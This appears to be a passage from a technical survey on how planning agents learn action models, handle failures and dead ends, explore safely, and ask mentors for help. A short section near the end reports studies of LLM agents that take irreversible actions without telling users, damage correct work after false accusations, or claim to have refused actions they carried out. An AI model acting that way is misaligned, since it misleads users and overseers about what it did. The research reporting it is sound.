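The truck will keep driving up to the barrier until its model changes. A failed crossing shows that the model is missing a condition, but often doesn't show which one. In the worst case, the agent has to fail once in almost every possible state before it finds the right condition. It needs far fewer failures if actions have only a few preconditions, and it can avoid failing altogether if a teacher demonstrates successful actions.

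### What a success and a failure rule out

Suppose the state also includes the truck's radio, which was off during all three recorded crossings. TruckAt = A, Loaded = no and Radio = off held every time, so each is a candidate precondition. The truck now tries to cross with the package on board and the radio on, and fails. If actions are deterministic, at least one of the two unmet candidates, Loaded = no and Radio = off, is a real precondition.

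If an empty truck later crosses with its radio on, the agent can delete Radio = off. That leaves only one explanation for the earlier failure, so Loaded = no must be a real precondition. Keeping records of failures is therefore useful, because a later success can make them more informative.

The same reasoning shows how much an attempt can teach. With k candidates, there are 2ᵏ possible sets of preconditions. Suppose the agent tries the action when j candidates are unmet. A success leaves only the 2ᵏ⁻ʲ sets that contain none of those j candidates, while a failure rules out exactly these sets and leaves all the others. In the terms of Aineto and Scala, both outcomes shrink the version space, but often by very different amounts. With ten candidates, the numbers are:

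| Unmet candidates | Sets left after a success | Sets left after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 512 |
| 2 | 256 | 768 |
| 5 | 32 | 992 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,023 |

An attempt with one unmet candidate precondition always halves the number of possible precondition sets. If the agent knows a state in which the action works and can change each value separately, it can therefore test all ten candidates in ten attempts. If an attempt with all ten unmet succeeds, none of them is a precondition, but a failure rules out only the empty set.

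Wrong effects are easier to correct because the state after a successful action shows what changed. A failed action that changes nothing gives no information about effects.

### Early systems that learned by acting

Yolanda Gil's EXPO, a system from the 1990s, started with an incomplete action model. When an action failed unexpectedly, EXPO looked for facts that had been true in earlier successful executions but were false this time, then ran experiments to find out which ones mattered.

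Xuemei Wang's OBSERVER watched an expert solve problems, then practised on new ones. It kept a restrictive and a permissive version of each action's preconditions. When an action succeeded, OBSERVER removed any unmet conditions from the restrictive version. When an action failed and only one condition in the restrictive version was unmet, it added that condition to the permissive version.

This logic can go wrong if actions sometimes fail by chance, because the agent may add a precondition to explain a failure that nothing in the recorded state caused. In such a domain, the agent needs to learn how often an action works in different circumstances.

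### PELA

Jiménez, Fernández and Borrajo (2013), in *Integrating Planning, Execution, and Learning to Improve Plan Execution*, describe a system called PELA that does this. It starts with a deterministic model and repeats four steps:

1. A planner makes a plan with the current model.
2. The agent executes the plan and compares each new state with the prediction. If they match, it labels the action a success. If they differ, it tries to replan. It labels the action a failure if the planner finds a new plan, and a dead end if not.
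3. For each action, a learning program builds a decision tree that predicts the label from the facts that held beforehand.
4. PELA adds the tree's predictions to the action model as costs or probabilities.

In one example, PELA recorded 352 drives in a tyre domain without roadside help. When the destination had a spare, there were 97 successes and 129 failures, and when it had none, there were 62 successes and 64 dead ends. The tree therefore distinguishes destinations with a spare from those without one. If a branch of the tree contains s successes in n attempts and no dead ends, PELA gives the action the cost

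*cost = −ln((1 + s) / (2 + n))*

For destinations with a spare, the estimated chance of success is 98/228, or about 43%, and the cost is about 0.84. An action the agent has never tried gets a chance of one half. A branch with a dead end gets a cost of 999,999,999, so the planner avoids it unless there is no other route.

In the bridge example, the estimated chance of success would depend on whether the tree separates loaded from empty crossings. After 20 successful empty crossings and one failed loaded crossing, a tree that separates them would give a loaded crossing a 1/3 chance of success, while one that doesn't would give every crossing a chance of 21/23, or 91%.

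Jiménez and colleagues tested PELA in six simulated domains. In each domain, it learned from 1,000 recorded actions and then attempted 15 new problems 30 times each. They used two planners, a version of FF with replanning and GPT, which reasons about probabilities. The table shows how many of the 450 attempts in each domain succeeded.

| Domain | Dead ends? | FF, original model | FF, learned costs | GPT, learned probabilities | GPT, true model |
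|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | no | 443 | 450 | 390 | 390 |
| Slippery-gripper | no | 369 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Rovers | no | 450 | 421 | 270 | 270 |
| OpenStacks | yes | 0 | 90 | 300 | 450 |
| Triangle-tireworld | yes | 5 | 50 | 373 | 304 |
| Satellite | yes | 0 | 300 | 300 | 420 |

Learning helped most in the domains with dead ends, where FF succeeded in 5 of 1,350 attempts with the original model and 440 with the learned costs. It did harm in Rovers, where failed moves have minor consequences and replanning is fast. The learned costs increased FF's total planning time there from about 28,000 to 350,000 seconds. In Triangle-tireworld, FF and GPT used the same learned knowledge, so FF's much lower score was due to the planner rather than a lack of data.

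PELA's learning also depended on how it chose actions during training. Random actions almost never led a rover to transmit data, because it first has to travel and take a sample. In Triangle-tireworld, an agent that always followed the planner took only the shortest routes, which lack spare tires, and its results did not improve. For the results in the table, PELA followed a planner three quarters of the time and otherwise acted at random.

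PELA keeps the original preconditions and effects and only adds information about when actions succeed, so it cannot remove an unnecessary precondition. It also learns to avoid dead ends by reaching them, which is acceptable in a simulator.

### The worst case for learning from failure

Suppose a machine with n on/off switches starts only with one particular combination of switch positions, which the agent doesn't know. Each failed attempt rules out one combination, so the agent may fail 2ⁿ − 1 times before only the right one is left. With 10 switches, that is 1,023 failures, and with 20 it is more than a million. If all combinations are equally likely, the average is half as many. Changing the order of attempts does not help, because a failure gives no evidence about which of the other combinations is right.

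Walsh and Littman (2008), in *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions*, proved that an agent cannot in general learn STRIPS actions efficiently from its own experience alone, but can if the number of preconditions is limited. Mehta and colleagues restate this positive result as a bound on mistakes. If the number of preconditions is constant, the number of wrong predictions about plans is at most polynomial.

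An optimistic learner can achieve such a bound by elimination. It lists every combination of at most k conditions and assumes that the action is applicable if at least one remaining combination holds. After a failure, it deletes every combination that held. Each failure therefore deletes at least one, and the correct combination always stays. With n yes/no variables, the number of combinations at the start is

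*N = 1 + 2n + 4 · C(n, 2) + … + 2ᵏ · C(n, k)*

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables out of n. The agent can fail at most N − 1 times with each action. For 20 variables, this is 800 failures if there are at most two preconditions, and 9,920 if there are at most three.

The actual number of failures can be much smaller. An agent that remembers only exact failed states could fail 1,024 times at the barrier if the state includes ten irrelevant yes/no variables. If it instead knows that crossing requires TruckAt = A and at most one other condition, the first failure rules out every value that held at the time as the missing condition. That leaves Loaded = no and the opposite values of the ten irrelevant variables. If the planner then changes one irrelevant variable before each new attempt, the truck can fail ten more times, or 11 in total. If it changed all ten before the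 second attempt, another failure would leave only Loaded = no. But a planner that looks for the shortest route to the goal would not add ten actions just to run this test.

### How demonstrations help

Walsh and Littman also showed that an agent can learn efficiently without a limit on preconditions if a teacher provides solutions on demand. In the switch example, the agent can start the machine after a single demonstration by copying the setting.

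A counting argument shows why this works more generally. Suppose an agent uses the conservative rule and asks the teacher for a solution whenever its planner finds none. The teacher's solution must contain an action that the agent's model does not permit at that point, because otherwise the planner could have found the same plan. From each demonstration, the agent therefore either learns a new action or deletes at least one learned precondition of an action it has already seen.

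With |A| actions and |X| variables, this can happen at most |A| × (|X| + 1) times. For the domain with 30 actions and 20 variables, the agent needs at most 630 demonstrations, and none of its own plans fails. Stern and Juba's bound for the same domain was about 12,600 trajectories, but those trajectories are drawn at random, and many may add nothing to the agent's model.

### Why a conservative agent cannot improve by itself

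Without a teacher, an agent that acts only on its conservative model never expands that model. The agent performs an action only in states where all of the action's learned preconditions hold, so the learning rule deletes none of them when the agent adds the new triplet to its data. The model also predicts the resulting state exactly, so there is no new effect to add. Each action the agent performs therefore leaves the model unchanged. An action without any recordings never appears in a plan, so the agent never learns about it either.

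The agent's experience also does not rule out any other model that fits its data. These models all permit the action, because their preconditions are subsets of L. They can differ only on whether the action sets a value that already holds, which does not affect the resulting state. They therefore all predict the same outcome, so observing it cannot distinguish between them. Even ten thousand deliveries by the long road would provide no new information about the bridge.

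This result depends on the same assumptions as the safety guarantee. If a plan fails, the agent learns that at least one of these assumptions is false. Otherwise, it can solve more tasks only by getting outside information or by trying actions that its safe model rules out, which the guarantee does not cover.

An optimistic agent tests its assumptions whenever it pursues a goal. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) call this "goal-directed falsification" in *OPINE-World*. If the agent's plan fails, the failure reveals an error in a part of the model that matters for that goal.

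### Choosing actions for what they reveal

An agent can also choose actions to find out which model is right. Lamanna and colleagues published a system called OLAM in 2021 that does this. According to Jewett and colleagues, OLAM plans several steps ahead to reach a state where competing models make different predictions. It learns only unconditional effects and does not allow for errors in the observations.

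Jewett and colleagues adapted this idea in their system, OHCAM. It gives each possible rule a weight, which it multiplies by α < 1 for every condition in the rule and by ε < 1 for every wrong prediction. A single faulty observation therefore makes the correct rule less likely but does not eliminate it. In the bridge example, suppose α = 0.5 and ε = 0.6. After one loaded crossing fails, the rule without the load condition has weight 0.6 and the rule with it has weight 0.5, so OHCAM still ranks the simpler rule higher. After a second failure, the weights are 0.36 and 0.5, and OHCAM ranks the rule with the load condition higher.

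OHCAM chooses its next action by simulating short action sequences and preferring those for which the weighted rules' predictions differ most. Crossing the bridge empty has no value as an experiment because both rules predict success. Crossing it loaded would be very informative, but the score used to compare sequences does not account for the risk of the bridge collapsing.

Jewett and colleagues allowed OHCAM 100 actions to learn each of six simulated domains. It then solved at least 96% of the test tasks in five domains and 70% in the sixth, CityCar. They also trained Conditional-SAM, the safe learner for conditional effects, on 100 actions that came mostly from expert demonstrations. Conditional-SAM solved 98% or more in two domains, 82% and 60% in two others, 10% in CityCar and none in Nurikabe. They explain that it needed more data because of its strict safety requirement, which also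 made its conditions too restrictive. OHCAM offers no comparable guarantee that its plans will work.

### When the missing condition is not in the language

All these methods assume that the agent can describe the condition it is looking for. If its states do not record whether the truck is loaded, the same crossing will sometimes work and sometimes fail in what looks like the same state. In a deterministic domain, such mixed outcomes show that the state description is missing something. OPINE-World records them and uses them to propose new distinctions.

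Courtis and colleagues tested the method on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The method raised the score of the language model Claude Opus 4.8 from 1.5% to 78.4% on the 25 public games. Without the component that tracks uncertain effects, the score was about 20 points lower.

*EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to robots. Its agent, which uses the language model Claude Opus 5, starts with a physics simulator that lacks some mechanism, such as glue, and writes code to add it. The agent also specifies what should be true after each step of a plan, for example that two blocks are attached. If that condition is more likely false than true after the step, the robot stops. The agent can then change the plan, run an experiment, adjust its estimates or rewrite the code.

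Suppose two glued blocks come apart during one lift and hold together during another, although they looked the same before both lifts. The agent can add a hidden variable for how long the blocks have been in contact and estimate how much time the glue needs to set.

Liang and colleagues ran EMPIRIC five times in each of five simulated domains. It solved every task in all 25 runs, while three other agents with the same language model did so in 14 to 16. One of these, which wrote its own simulator from scratch, succeeded in 16. An agent that was given the correct physics also succeeded in all 25. EMPIRIC needed 12–18% more steps than that agent in three domains, 74% more in a fourth, and 8% fewer in the fifth. The extra steps may be partly due to learning.

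### Keeping several repairs

After a failure, an agent may have to act before it knows which correction is right. Hwang and Won (*Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, 2026) compared choosing one correction with keeping every correction that fits the observations. They simulated 24 devices with two stages each. Each stage accepts some combinations of four yes/no settings, according to a hidden rule. The controller starts with a wrong rule for each stage and six observations. The language model GPT-6 Astra proposed corrected rules from these observations, and 16 of its 48 proposals were completely right.

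For each task, the controller either tries one of four routes through the device or uses a backup that costs 8 and always works. If the route fails, the controller must use the backup as well. Suppose a route has two stages that cost 1.5 each, the first is certain to accept, and the second accepts with probability p. The expected cost of trying the route is then 3 + 8(1 − p), which is less than 8 if p is greater than 3/8. A controller that uses a single rule treats p as either 0 or 1, so it never tries a route that the rule predicts will fail. If it also considers other rules that fit the observations, it may estimate that p is above 3/8 and try the route.

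Hwang and Won gave half of the weight to the language model's proposal and divided the other half equally among all rules that fit. Over 1,536 separate tasks, this reduced the total cost by 2.14% compared with trusting the proposal alone, from 9,227.25 to 9,029.75. Costs fell on 8 devices, stayed the same on 7 and rose on 9.

The controller could also run diagnostic tests. When each test cost 0.25, testing lowered the total cost by another 7.83%. At a cost of 1 per test, the reduction was only about 0.1%, and at 4 the controller ran no tests. These costs assume that the controller can test either stage directly. When the cost of a test also included resetting the device and getting through the first stage, testing no longer lowered the total cost on separate tasks. A controller that gave equal weight to all fitting rules had a total cost of 9,278 with tests and 9,263.75 without them. The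 controller that gave half of the weight to the proposal ran no tests if it considered only those likely to lower the total cost. When it instead chose tests by how much information they gave relative to their cost, its total cost rose to 13,672.5.

Hwang and Won then let the controller carry over what it had learned through 64 tasks on each device, with up to four tests per device. The table shows the total costs.

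| Initial weights | No tests | Tests chosen to save money | Tests chosen for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half on the language model's proposal | 8,500.25 | 8,069.25 | 8,216.25 |
| Equal for all fitting rules | 7,959.50 | 7,977.75 | 7,920.50 |

Tests reduced costs by up to 5% for the controller that favoured the proposal, but that controller still spent more than the one that began with equal weights and bought no tests. With equal weights, tests chosen to save money slightly increased the total cost. Tests chosen for information lowered it by 0.5%, but that difference is too small to be reliable with 24 devices.

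A likely reason is that the controller with equal weights learned more from its ordinary work. A controller learns nothing about the device when it chooses the backup. Without tests, the controller with equal weights chose the backup immediately in 571 tasks, compared with 741 for the controller that favoured the proposal, so it saw the results of more attempts. It discovered 30 of the language model's 32 wrong rules, while the other controller discovered 16.

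## When do irreversible actions decide between the two approaches?

Replanning, plan repair and model repair all start from the state the agent is in after a failure, so they can succeed only if some plan still leads from that state to the goal. The controller in Hwang and Won's experiments could always switch to a backup that cost 8 and never failed, but a truck on a collapsing bridge has no such backup.

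### What a failure can cost

At the barrier, a failed crossing costs the truck only time, because the truck can still take the long road.

Other failures use up something the agent cannot replace. Suppose the truck has fuel for four drives, and each failed attempt at the bridge burns as much as one drive. After two failures it can still take the long road, which needs two drives, but a third failure strands it. Allowing three attempts before banning an action was sensible when failures only wasted time, but here it would lose the delivery.

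If the bridge collapses, the first failure is a dead end. The agent may still learn that loaded trucks break the bridge, but this knowledge can only help with other packages.

### A break-even calculation

A constructed example shows how many failures may be permanent before caution pays. Suppose a solved task is worth V. A conservative planner refuses a solvable task with probability ε, and otherwise its plan works. A reactive agent always finds a plan, but the plan fails with probability p. With probability q, a failure is permanent, so the agent loses V and also suffers a further loss L, such as the price of the truck. Any other failure costs c to mend, and the agent then completes the task. If each task involves at most one failure, the average values are

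*conservative value = (1 − ε)V*

*reactive value = V − p[q(V + L) + (1 − q)c]*

With V = 10, ε = 0.2, p = 0.3, c = 1 and L = 100, the conservative value is 8 and the reactive value is 9.7 − 32.7q. They are equal when q is about 5.2%. If one failure in ten is permanent, the reactive agent earns only 6.4 per task, less than a planner that turns down a fifth of the tasks it could have solved. In general,

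*break-even q = (εV/p − c) / (V + L − c)*

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Break-even q |
|---|---|
| none | 5.2% |
| no further loss (L = 0) | 63% |
| L = 1,000 | 0.6% |
| plans fail less often (p = 0.1) | 17% |
| mending is expensive (c = 5) | 1.6% |
| fewer refusals (ε = 0.05) | 0.6% |
| hardly any refusals (ε = 0.02) | none |

The conservative planner is better in the last row even if the reactive agent can repair every failure. This happens whenever ε is below pc/V, which is 3% here. More trajectories therefore help the conservative planner by reducing refusals, though they may also improve the reactive agent's model and lower p.

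The two versions of the bridge are the extreme cases. If every failure is like the one at the barrier, q is 0 and the reactive agent earns 9.7. If every failure is like the collapse, q is 1 and it loses 23 per task on average. When the kind of failure is uncertain, the agent can use its estimated probability of a collapse as q, because the reactive value changes linearly with q. With these numbers, the estimated probability of the barrier would have to be about 95% before the reactive approach was worthwhile. The case for crossing is even weaker for the delivery to C, because the conservative planner can complete that task by driving one extra stretch.

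### What the agent cannot know about p and q

The agent can limit ε before it acts, because the bound that Stern and Juba proved depends only on the number of trajectories and the size of the domain. The agent has no comparable bound for p or q, because recordings of successful executions do not show how often an optimistic plan will fail or how bad the failures will be. Once it starts acting, it can estimate p by counting its failures, but each correction to the model changes its plans and makes the old count less relevant.

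Estimating q is harder, since only failures provide data. If failures are independent, the agent needs to observe 57 failures, all mendable, to be 95% confident that q is below 5.2%. That takes about 190 tasks at p = 0.3. If q is actually 5.2%, the agent should expect about three permanent failures in those tasks, each with a loss of 110.

If a permanent failure would destroy an agent, every failure in its own records is one it survived, whatever the true value of q. The agent can learn about permanent failures only from the records of agents that were destroyed, or from people who know the domain.

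Even data that contain permanent failures may not be enough if the model represents them badly. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (Hu, 2026) studied models that compress each camera image into a list of numbers and predict how actions change the list. The planner looks for actions whose predicted result is close to the goal. A cup that has slid and a cup that has tipped over can look similar, so ordinary training may give them similar lists, even though the agent can undo only the slide.

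Hu trained such models on 50,000 random transitions in each of four small simulated environments. In one, a hard push could tip a cup over, and in another, the agent could walk off a cliff. Hu tested whether distances in the model separated irreversible transitions from the rest. An existing method, LeWorldModel, scored between 0.39 and 0.59, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When the goal was forty steps away, planning with LeWorldModel and two other standard methods failed in 38–52% of trials with the cup and 41–76% at the cliff, mostly because of irreversible events.

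Hu's own method uses a distance between states that depends on direction. Training shortens the distance from one state to another if the second often follows the first. In the data, upright cups get tipped over but tipped cups never become upright, so the distance from tipped to upright becomes large without anyone labelling tipping as irreversible. This method scored between 0.95 and 1.00. But the evidence is a single preprint on toy environments, and the model learned this because the random agent tipped over many cups.

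### What to aim for when dead ends are possible

Even with a correct model, an agent needs an objective that handles dead ends sensibly. Probabilistic planners usually aim to reach the goal at the lowest expected cost. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, explain why this objective can fail. An agent in a dead end keeps incurring costs and never reaches the goal, so its total cost is infinite, and any chance of this makes the expected cost infinite too. The objective still works if the agent can avoid dead ends with certainty, so the climber on the roof would call for help. But if all courses of action carry some risk, they all have infinite expected cost, and the objective ranks a 1% risk no better than a 99% risk.

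One solution is to assign failure a finite penalty D. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of someone who remembers only on the day of a concert in another city that they have a ticket. A private jet would almost certainly get them there on time. A regular flight with a connection is much cheaper but may arrive too late. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the regular flight is the rational choice.

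If the agent incurs the penalty D only on arrival in a dead end, a state from which it might still reach the goal can look worse than a dead end. Suppose D is 100 and a state offers one action, which costs 1.01 and reaches the goal with probability 1% and a dead end otherwise. The state's expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, compared with 100 for a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up at any point and incur D. This is equivalent to adding an action that costs D and ends the task, which turns the problem into an ordinary one without dead ends.

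When no finite penalty for failure seems right, as with a deadly accident on Mount Everest, one proposal is to choose the policy with the highest probability of reaching the goal. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for each state. Cost matters only as a tie-breaker between policies with the same probability of success, and it is calculated only over the executions that succeed. A policy with a slightly higher chance of success is therefore preferred no matter how much higher its cost is.

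Kolobov and colleagues prove that the two objectives lead to the same policies when the penalty D for permanent failure is large enough. In their example, a risky action costs 1 and fails permanently half the time, while a safe action costs 3. The risky action's expected cost is 1 + 0.5D, so the safe action is better when D is above 4. For the climber, any penalty above 2.5 is enough. Below the threshold, minimizing expected cost can select a policy with an arbitrarily low chance of success. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to find the threshold in advance, but they say a large enough value is usually easy to guess.

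Neither objective quite fits the choice between the conservative and the reactive agent, because both treat giving up as no better than a disaster. With the numbers used above, the conservative planner reaches the goal in 80% of tasks and the reactive agent in 1 − 0.3q of them, so maximizing the probability of success would favour the reactive agent until 67% of its failures were permanent. An alpinist who maximized the probability of reaching the summit would never stay in camp, since staying gives no chance of reaching it. If refusing a task is acceptable but wrecking the truck is not, the agent needs a separate penalty for the wreck. L is that penalty in the calculation, and it lowers the break-even point from 63% to 5.2%.

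### What it costs to compute

Maximizing the probability of success is also harder to compute. Kolobov and colleagues solved 21 competition problems from two domains, Exploding Blocks World and Drive, once with that objective and once with a penalty of 500 for reaching a dead end. Planning with the penalty was at least ten times as fast, and the resulting policies were optimal under both objectives. The speedup was largest on problems where the agent could avoid dead ends altogether.

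The difficulty comes from loops. A search algorithm for this objective usually starts by assuming that every state might lead to the goal with probability 1, then lowers these estimates. If two states lead to each other, each one's estimate can be based on the other's, so both stay at 1 even if the agent would only move back and forth between them. Ordinary action costs make a loop less attractive with every round, but without them the algorithm has to explicitly find and remove such loops.

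Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, tested many algorithms for this objective on 1,089 problems. Search guided by estimates solved 9% more problems even when every estimate started at 1, and 12% more when the program could also recognize some dead ends. A better way of removing loops increased the number solved by 32% on problems that contain them. It checks only the actions in the current best policy instead of all actions that look equally good.

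Their test for dead ends uses all-outcomes determinization, which lets the planner choose the outcome of every action. If the planner still finds no way to the goal, the state is certainly a dead end. The test also detects when the agent has too little of a resource left for any plan in the determinized model, as when a truck has fuel for one drive but needs to make two. With a safe learned model, however, a state that fails this test may not be a real dead end, because the model may leave out actions that would reach the goal.

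A limited budget can also make planning easier in one respect. If every action uses up some of the budget, the agent never returns to the same state, so the problem has no loops.

An engineer may only need to know whether the maximum chance of success exceeds some threshold, as is true of many decisions, rather than its exact value. The program can then keep a lower and an upper bound on the probability and stop as soon as either bound gives the answer. Stopping early increased the number of problems solved by 8% for a threshold of 0.2 and 7% for a threshold of 0.9. In the conference version, *Revisiting Goal Probability Analysis in Probabilistic Planning* (2016), Steinmetz and colleagues report that the baseline method, which examines every reachable state, failed only when it could not build the full set of states.

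### Exploring without losing the way back

To improve its model, an agent must try actions whose results it does not know. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) allows such actions as long as the agent can probably get back. Most exploration algorithms assume that an agent can eventually reach every state from every other state, a property called *ergodicity*. This assumption fails when a helicopter crashes or a skier descends into a valley without a lift.

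The agent has a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over possible models of its world, and a home state to which it may be recalled at a random time. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy that would bring the agent home after the recall with probability at least δ. The agent picks the δ-safe policy that it expects to reveal the most about its world.

Even if every possible world contains a way back, the agent may not know which way to take. If it knows that one of two paths leads home but not which one, it may choose wrongly. Hindsight optimization fails for the same reason in the example of the climber and the drainpipes.

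Averaging the possible worlds into one model does not work either, because it can make an irreversible action look reversible. Suppose a rover can go down a slope, but there is a 20% chance that the slope is too steep for it to climb back up. In the average model, each attempt to climb succeeds with probability 0.8, so a rover that keeps trying eventually gets back. In reality, the steepness does not change between attempts, so a rover that fails once will keep failing.

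Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a program can check efficiently. It keeps the average model but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain transition. On the slope, the penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt, and the rover needs 1.25 attempts on average, for a total of 0.4. The estimated chance of return is therefore 1 − 0.4 = 60%, although the true chance is 80%. The stricter condition rules out some acceptable trips, but every trip it allows also meets the original condition.

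The method was tested on a simulated rover that explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover reduced uncertainty about the terrain, measured by entropy.

| Required chance of return | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
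| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| no requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The rover without a safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 limit to the average model did just as badly. A required chance of 1.0 was impossible to meet. Some caution therefore helped the rover learn, but it learned more when it accepted a moderate risk than when it accepted almost none. These figures come from one area, and a different limit might work better on other terrain.

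The guarantee is also weaker than "98% safe" may suggest. The algorithm makes a new policy after every step and takes the current state as the new home, so the limit applies to each policy rather than to the whole mission. The guarantee also depends on the agent's beliefs. Suppose a truck that crosses the bridge can always drive back to A. At δ = 0.98, an exact test would allow the loaded crossing if the agent put the probability of a collapse at 1% and forbid it at 50%, and the trajectories do not establish which figure is right.

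Requiring a way back can also rule out actions that would reach the goal, such as driving a truck across a bridge that collapses right after the crossing.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes SafeMDP, a later algorithm that provides similar guarantees with less computation. It starts from a set of states known to be safe and cautiously extends this set using what it learns about nearby states. It applies only to deterministic worlds with finitely many states.

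### Asking someone who knows

Sometimes caution is not enough for an agent to choose the right action. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a world with two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. An agent that has tried neither cannot guarantee a good result without further information, and refusing to choose would also forgo the high rewards.

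Their agent can ask a *mentor*, who shows what they would do in the current state. It works as follows:

1. A learning program, trained on some of the mentor's earlier answers, suggests an action.
2. The agent looks for the most similar earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action.
3. If the state is similar enough, the agent follows the suggestion. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies the answer.

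The agent also asks at random moments, to train the program that makes the suggestions. The agent starts with no knowledge of the world, cannot return to the start after an error, and may never see the same state twice.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the number of steps grows, the agent's average reward per step approaches or exceeds the mentor's, and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help tends to zero. They believe this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high rewards and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded world where some errors are irreparable. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed finitely many states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one.

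The proof assumes *local generalization*, meaning that an action the mentor takes in one state must carry nearly the same risk in a similar state. In the paper's example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray normally means much the same as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the agent's measure of similarity must treat the two spots as different. The proof also assumes a limit on how complicated the mentor's behaviour may be.

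In the bridge example, the program might suggest crossing with the package because the mentor has often crossed without it. If the state consists of yes/no variables coded as 0 and 1, any two different states are at least 1 apart, which is more than the permitted distance, so the agent would ask first. But it would also ask if only the truck's radio had changed. A coarser distance measure would avoid that extra question, but it might treat the loaded truck like an empty one.

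The agent may need to ask a very large number of questions. In the part of the proof about avoiding catastrophe, the upper bound on the share of steps where the agent asks a question shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Ignoring constant factors, the bound falls to 10% after 10,000 steps if n is 1, but only after 10²² steps if n is 10. An agent in an orderly world may need far fewer questions than the bound allows.

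The mentor is also the standard against which the agent is judged, so the guarantee allows the agent to drive a loaded truck onto the bridge if the mentor would do the same.

### Which settings call for a guarantee?

Researchers who work on safe models often motivate them with settings where failure has serious consequences. The break-even calculation suggests that it also matters whether a failure is permanent and whether the agent can replan after it.

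The medical nanorobots that Stern and Juba describe are the clearest case for guaranteeing plans in advance. If the robots lack the computing power to replan, a failure that another agent could recover from still ends their task, so q is effectively 1. Even if failure causes no further loss, the reactive approach in the example would have a value of 7, compared with 8 for the conservative planner.

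Mordoch and colleagues give autonomous vehicles, high-end robotics and medical treatment planning as examples. An expensive robot does not always need a guarantee. If a technician can repair the damage for a known price, the failure belongs under c, and even a high c may be acceptable if failures are rare. Doctors can usually change a treatment after seeing how the patient responds, but a severe allergic reaction may leave no time to do so. A vehicle can replan after a wrong turn but not after a fatal crash. Plaut and colleagues think asking for help suits such cases because a doctor or backup driver may already be present.

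A Mars rover can replan, but it cannot count on help. According to Moldovan and Abbeel, a message from Earth takes 16.6 minutes to arrive, and the rover could drive about 20 metres in that time. Nobody can pull it out of a crater, so before descending a slope it has to judge for itself whether it will be able to climb back up.

Their example of a novice helicopter pilot shows that an agent can sometimes change q. Beginners stay so low that they can land safely just by switching off the engine. They may make as many mistakes as they would higher up, but they can recover from nearly all of them.

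### Confirming first or undoing afterwards

Software agents that use language models to manage files or bookings can likewise either check before a risky action or try to undo it later. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which a program can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, where only some actions can be exactly reversed. The paper counts an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensating would cost too much.

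Some systems prepare for failure by recording how to reverse each step. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of them, SagaLLM and STRATUS, which undo the steps in reverse order when something goes wrong. POLAR itself works out the recovery steps beforehand and shows them to whoever must approve the action. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool that returns it to an earlier state with a note on what went wrong. This resembles replanning with a corrected model, except that the agent also returns to its earlier state.

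Some evidence supports checking before acting. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. In one experiment, the surrounding software held back destructive actions until the agent cited evidence from the workspace or the user confirmed a second time. Across runs with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, this reduced unnecessary corrections by about 72%. A written rule about evidence was better at stopping the agents from admitting to mistakes they had not made, but false admissions led to less damage when the software held back destructive actions.

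The comparison was with agents that had no such check. No study yet seems to compare confirming with undoing on the same tasks, so the 72% does not show that confirming is better.

Someone must also notice a mistake before it can be undone. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents acted more often when they could undo the action, but in one condition 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. In 63% of the runs where the model Qwen3.5-27B made an irreversible cancellation, it mentioned only afterward that another record had also matched the request. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports something worse: agents carry out an irreversible action and then claim to have refused it, which gives a user who believes them no reason to look for the damage.

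## Can an agent combine guarantees before acting with correction while acting?

A planner with a safe model either returns a plan that is certain to work or returns no plan. An agent can also accept a plan that will probably work and correct its actions if the plan fails. To estimate the plan's chance of success before acting, the agent needs a list of possible errors in its model.

### Plans that work in most of the possible models

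Nguyen and colleagues let the person who writes a model mark some preconditions and effects as merely possible. Each has a weight, which is the writer's estimate of the probability that it is real, or one half if the writer gives no estimate. With K such unknowns there are 2ᴷ complete models, and one of them is assumed to describe the real domain. The *robustness* of a plan measures how likely it is to work across these models:

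*robustness = total probability of the complete models in which the plan reaches the goal*

If the unknown preconditions and effects are independent, a model's probability is the product of one factor for each. The factor is the weight of that precondition or effect if the model includes it, and one minus the weight if it does not.

In the earlier two-action example, the first action achieves the goal if it can run, and the second may achieve it too. One of the three unknowns is a side effect that makes no difference, so each row of the table covers two of the eight models.

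| First action has the precondition | Second action achieves the goal | Plan | Probability, equal weights | Probability, first weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | works | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| yes | no | fails | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| no | yes | works | 0.25 | 0.05 |
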